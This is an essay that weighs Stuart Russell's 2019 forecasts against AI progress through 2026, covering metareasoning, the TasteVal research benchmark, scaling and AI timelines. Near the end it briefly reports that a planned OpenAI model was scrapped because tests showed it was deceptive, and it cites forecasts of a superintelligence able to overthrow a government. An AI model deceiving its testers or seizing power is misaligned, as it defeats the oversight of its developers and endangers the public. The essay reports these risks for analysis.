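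Weak judgement matters for long plans because an agent has to decide whether one stage is good enough to build the next on, and in most work there is no automatic test for this. On well-specified computer tasks, agents can now do much of the planning over long time scales that Russell spoke of. They seem to do it mainly with actions that people had already invented, so they have mostly not met the demand in his book that machines build the library of actions themselves.

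### When is a thought worth having?

For each move in a game of Go, AlphaGo performed millions or billions of computations of the same kind, extending a line of play and evaluating the position at the end. Russell estimates that Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016, probably made no more than a few thousand per move, but of many different kinds. A human player divides the board into separate battles, sets goals such as keeping a group of stones alive, and dismisses whole classes of moves because they ignore a threat.

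In principle, there is a precise way to choose what to think about. Russell and Eric Wefald published it in 1991, and *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to language models. The value of a computation is the expected value of the best choice after thinking, minus the value of the best choice now, minus the cost of thinking:

VOC(c) = E[max over a of U(a | b′)] − max over a of U(a | b) − cost(c).

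Here c is the computation, b is what the agent believes now, b′ is what it will believe afterwards, and U(a | b) is how good action a looks given beliefs b. The agent should perform the computation with the highest value. If no computation has a positive value, it should stop thinking and act.

Suppose action A is worth 10, while action B has a 0.2 probability of being worth 15 and is otherwise worth 6.25. B is worth 8 on average, so an agent that has to choose at once should take A. If it first finds out what B is worth, it will switch to B one time in five and gain 5 when it does. The average gain is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so finding out is worthwhile if the effort uses up 0.5 in value, but not if it uses up 1.5. If B could never be worth more than 9, finding out would have no benefit because the agent would choose A anyway.

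An agent that evaluates computations one at a time can stop thinking too soon. Suppose that finding out about B is worth 1 and takes two steps, each with a penalty of 0.3, and that the first step reveals nothing by itself. The first step alone looks like a loss of 0.3, but the two together are worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes one remedy, which is to treat thinking as a series of decisions in which every computation carries a penalty and the reward comes when the agent acts. But working out the best series of computations can take longer than the original decision would have.

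Reasoning models work without an exact solution to this problem. Training rewards them for correct answers, which strengthens whatever habits make such answers more likely. Those habits can include breaking a problem into parts, checking a result or abandoning a failing approach, and nobody has to program them separately. Because a reasoning model does much of its work in words, it can also mix kinds of thinking that AlphaGo's search could not. This is real progress on organising a mixture of computations, which Russell said nobody knew how to do.

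But a reward for correct answers alone leaves out the last term in the formula, the amount subtracted for thinking. In the example, it would favour finding out about B even if that amount were 1.5. Developers can add a penalty, for instance by subtracting a little for each extra word, though the right penalty depends on how much the answer matters and how soon somebody needs it. People also partly decide how much a model thinks when they run it at low, medium or maximum effort.

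### Choosing experiments

Choosing an experiment is a related skill. Like a thought, an experiment takes time and is worth running if its result might change what one does next, but it also provides information that thinking alone can't. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, at least two on each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

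They measured efficiency in chip time. If a model needs 10 hours to reach a score that took the expert 20, its multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Much of the recent gain therefore comes from reaching good results sooner.

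Jaffe and Sherburn counted only chip time against the models. Thinking was unrestricted within an overall limit of 120 hours, so the main results show little about whether models stop thinking at the right time. Even at maximum effort, Opus 5.0 sometimes sat idle while an experiment was running. In a more revealing variation on the test, Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep thinking until it had produced 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or the experiment had finished. It then often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results and set conditions for abandoning an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, for 53% more money. The confidence interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, is wide enough to include no improvement, but the result suggests that the model had been stopping too soon by the test's standard.

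Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had less protection against mistaking luck for progress. It also packed several training runs into one experiment and rarely dropped an idea midway.

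An agent that can predict an experiment's result does not need to run the experiment, so Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. On their scale, guessing that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.61, and the lowest possible error was about 0.21 because of random variation between runs. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors.

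The runs also provide evidence about invention. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the models' chosen solutions by how far they departed from published work. Most of the efficient ones combined known methods, and none contained a major component new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs found none either. But the human experts' solutions had no such component either, so combining known methods was enough to match or beat good researchers on problems of this size. A fair test of invention would need problems that known methods cannot solve.

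All eight problems came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn prepared versions that hid the scoring method. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, though with only four problems neither drop was statistically significant. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that part often predicted the real score poorly.

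## Did progress need new ideas, and how does Russell's timescale look now?

### A test for new ideas

Every advance in AI builds on earlier work and adds something new, so arguments about novelty are hard to settle. Russell's thought experiment about a team with unlimited resources offers a better test. An advance was a conceptual breakthrough in his sense if the team could not have achieved it in 2019 with any amount of spending on methods it already knew.

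Most improvements in AI methods fail this test because they save computing power, which a rich enough team could buy instead. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth rates to get 11.25: 1.5 for the computing power a dollar buys, 2.5 for the money spent on it, and 3 for the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms contribute about 45% of this growth on a logarithmic scale, so ideas have mattered a lot. But Genewein and colleagues attribute the efficiency gains mostly to many small changes, not to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Tripling efficiency every year for seven years multiplies it by about 2,200, and a team with unlimited resources could in principle have used 2,200 times as many chips instead.

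One weakness of this argument is that researchers measure efficiency at a level of performance that both the old and the new methods can reach. The old methods might have levelled off well below today's models, however much hardware they had.

### Scaling or invention?

The dates suggest that progress came more from scaling than from new ideas. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, two years before Russell's book, and OpenAI introduced GPT-3 less than eight months after the book. GPT-3 used much the same method as GPT-2, from early 2019, but was more than 100 times larger. Gwern writes in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many people scoffed at spending so much for moderate gains on benchmarks.

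That year a commenter in an online discussion checked Russell's list against GPT-3. DeepMind's AlphaStar had already learned to play StarCraft, a video game in which players cannot see the whole map, which might suggest that incomplete information would not be a serious obstacle. The commenter asked whether GPT-3's ability to do simple arithmetic suggested the same about language. If so, cumulative learning, discovering actions and managing thinking would remain. Arithmetic was weak evidence, since a program can add numbers without understanding a story, but language was the right item to ask about first.

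Scaling also seems to explain much of agents' later progress. Rob Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* says that in October 2025 many people in the industry thought agents would need continual learning, or some other major change in design, before they could do significant jobs. Two months later, programmers were letting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 work on whole projects alone. Wiblin knew of no progress on the supposed obstacles. The best explanation he had found was that developers used more data, computing power and reinforcement learning until models made few enough mistakes to finish long tasks. Small gains in reliability have large effects on such tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and that chance rises to 90% if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time.

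Reasoning models are the best candidate for a new idea of the kind Russell called for. Wiblin cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 40 benchmarks. The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times faster once reasoning models arrived in September 2024, though other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown fairly steadily for a decade, roughly quadrupling each year, so hardware alone would not explain a sudden change of pace.

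A team with unlimited resources could probably have built a reasoning model in 2019. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and many problems had answers that a computer could check. The team would have lacked a language model that solved enough hard problems for reinforcement learning to have successes to reward, which scaling later provided. Somebody also had to see how much a model would gain from writing out its working, but that was a modest idea that the team could probably have found by trying things. Reasoning models look more like a good combination of known methods than a conceptual breakthrough, unless Russell would count the right combination as one.

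Russell's prediction that the team would fail still stands, since nobody has yet built human-level AI. Companies have had seven more years of ideas and, by Wiblin's estimate, are investing about $600 billion in AI in 2026. Russell's explanation for the failure looks weaker now. He expected the system to fail because it could not understand its situation or foresee the results of its actions. Current agents do both well enough to finish some tasks that take people days. Their clearest weaknesses are retaining what they learn and judging work that has no automatic test.

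Many researchers shared Russell's doubts about scaling. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that included Russell published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In it, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that four sources of progress have all kept working since then: pretraining on text, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and the software that turns models into agents. The respondents may still prove right, because AGI has not arrived. But "current approaches" covered much more in 2025 than in 2019. GPT-3 depended almost entirely on pretraining, so people who say today that scaling is working usually mean a broader method than the one Russell rejected.

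### Russell's view since 2019

Russell has not changed his mind about scaling. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), a few months before GPT-3, he welcomed signs that researchers were beginning to combine learning from data with the older approach of explicit knowledge and reasoning. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) predicted that over the coming decade AI would probably move back towards modular systems based on logic and probability, with deep learning connecting them to raw perception. He called it "overly optimistic" to suggest that more data or computing power would be enough. In his view, language systems already processed thousands of times more text than any human had read, yet their understanding was brittle and often parrot-like.

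That decade has years left, but so far the leading companies have mostly done the opposite. Mathematics is a partial exception. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts, many of them translated into the language of Lean, a program that uses logic to check each step of a proof. Neural networks and logic work together here, but the network produces the proofs and logic is used only to check them, whereas Russell expected the logical part to contain the knowledge.

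After ChatGPT appeared, Russell told CNN (2023) that large language models could bring general-purpose AI one step closer. In December 2025 he told Whitworth that chatbots might have "reached pretty much the plateau" because developers had used up the high-quality text (*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*). That same month, programmers were discovering how capable agents had become.

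In January 2026 Russell granted that reasoning models, which he described as language models combined with classical search methods, were closer to AGI, but he thought they would probably not be enough. He gave about a 25% chance that the necessary breakthroughs would arrive before the AI investment bubble burst. A month later he said "I've never really bought into this scaling argument", according to *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*. He still thought AGI was several major breakthroughs away.

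### Circuits and programs

Russell's main technical objection is that neural networks are circuits, which represent general knowledge poorly. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a February 2026 podcast interview, quotes him calling programs "massively more expressive and capable than circuits".

A circuit is a fixed set of elements through which signals pass from input to output. A program can repeat a step as often as a problem requires. A child learns to add two numbers by adding one column of digits, carrying, and repeating this for each column. A program can do this in a few lines, however long the numbers are. An ordinary adding circuit has separate parts for each column, so one built for ten-digit numbers cannot add eleven-digit ones, and doubling the number of columns doubles the size of the circuit.

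Russell also objects that neural networks need far too much data. He said people can learn some things from four or five examples that might take current systems four or five billion. The objections are connected, because a system that learns one general rule needs only enough examples to identify it, while a system that learns many separate parts may need examples for each.

A defender of language models can reply that a model runs many times to produce an answer. It produces a word, adds it to the text and runs again on the result, so the text serves as a memory and the model can repeat a step many times. It can add long numbers by writing out the columns one by one, or it can write an ordinary program and run it. A single pass through the circuit is therefore a poor guide to what the whole system can compute. But the network may still be poor at learning general rules. The transformer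 trained on orbits predicted positions almost perfectly without finding Newton's law, which is the kind of failure one would expect from Russell's argument.

The best reply to the objection about data is that a model needs the billions of examples only once, in training. Afterwards it can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, much as an adult learns a card game quickly after years of learning other things. Developers can also make more data. Genewein and colleagues think that training models on the results of their own actions, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome the shortage of good text fairly smoothly. But what a model learns from its prompt does not last, and it is much harder to reward success on tasks where a computer can't check the results.

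Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, supports Russell here, which is surprising because his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued that general methods that exploit more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. Sutton now thinks language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and he and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton also thinks networks' tendency to lose old skills as they learn new ones is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm the two already have. If he is right, closing one of the most important gaps may take less invention than Russell supposes.

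### How far off is superintelligence?

Some of the book's first critics doubted that superintelligence would come at all. David Leslie, reviewing it in *Nature* in October 2019, wrote that Russell "fails to convince" readers that a "second intelligent species" will ever arrive. In the *New York Times*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that a machine could surpass the generality and flexibility of human intelligence while keeping a computer's speed, precision and programmability. Language models partly support her view, since they are much more general than earlier programs but also make up facts. But they can recover a good deal of precision by running ordinary programs and proof checkers, so the trade-off seems less strict than she thought.

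Russell's timescale now looks slow to many forecasters. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel in an interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that if nothing slows progress, he sees a one-in-three chance that within a year there will be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that one will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

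These dates are for different milestones. AI could surpass every human expert without being able to do physical work, but full automation presumably also requires capable robots. Small changes in the milestone can move the same people's forecasts by decades. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the same chance of machines being able to fully automate every occupation at 2116. The survey predates reasoning models, and views have probably changed since.

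Russell's eighty years end in the 2090s, more than half a century after Erdil's median forecast for what may be a harder target. Recent experience also counts against long forecasts. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results do not show that the shortest forecasts are right, because people can underestimate progress on measurable tasks and still be wrong about how soon it leads to superintelligence.

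### What is left of the breathing space?

Many of the short forecasts rely on AI speeding up AI research. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed a METR report on this acceleration among the three big stories of one week in November. In July, Wiblin reported Anthropic's claim that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code and had become a key contributor to its own improvement. The 80% figure is self-reported, and it does not measure how much faster the research goes.

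Faster coding may not speed up the rest of AI research. Wiblin points out that coding is only one part of the work, and takes up less of the staff's time as AI does more of it. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it instantaneous, research would go twice as fast, but further improvements in coding would not make it any faster.

Still, AI's growing share of the work matters for Russell's argument, because AI might find the missing ideas sooner than people would. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, despite arguing for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities. So it is possible to agree with Russell about much of what is missing and still reject his timescale.

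If superintelligence arrived by 2030, it would fall well within the lifetime of Russell's children, as he forecast. But it would come only about eleven years after his book. He expected some breathing space because several major breakthroughs still lay ahead. That reasoning would have failed, either because AI did not need them all or because they came much faster than he expected.

Russell wanted this time for research on how to control such systems. In 2019 he had expected the lack of ideas to provide it. In December 2025 he told Whitworth there was a 75% chance that the AI bubble would burst, and hoped this would bring "a decade of respite" in which to redirect the technology towards safe systems. In October 2026 he told The Information, for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, "I think it's about time", after OpenAI scrapped its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model because tests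 showed it was deceptive.

Russell said in February 2026 that the industry was "nowhere close" to earning a substantial return on its investment. Revenue has since grown very quickly. In July Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic alone to reach more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026, though he estimated that the data centres the industry is paying for this year would need to bring in about $600 billion annually. In *We could hit a wall* (2026), the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warned that stalled progress could cause a financial crash, but thought it more likely that progress would continue. Genewein and colleagues are less sure. They think current methods could reach their natural limits by the end of the decade, which might give Russell his breathing space after all.
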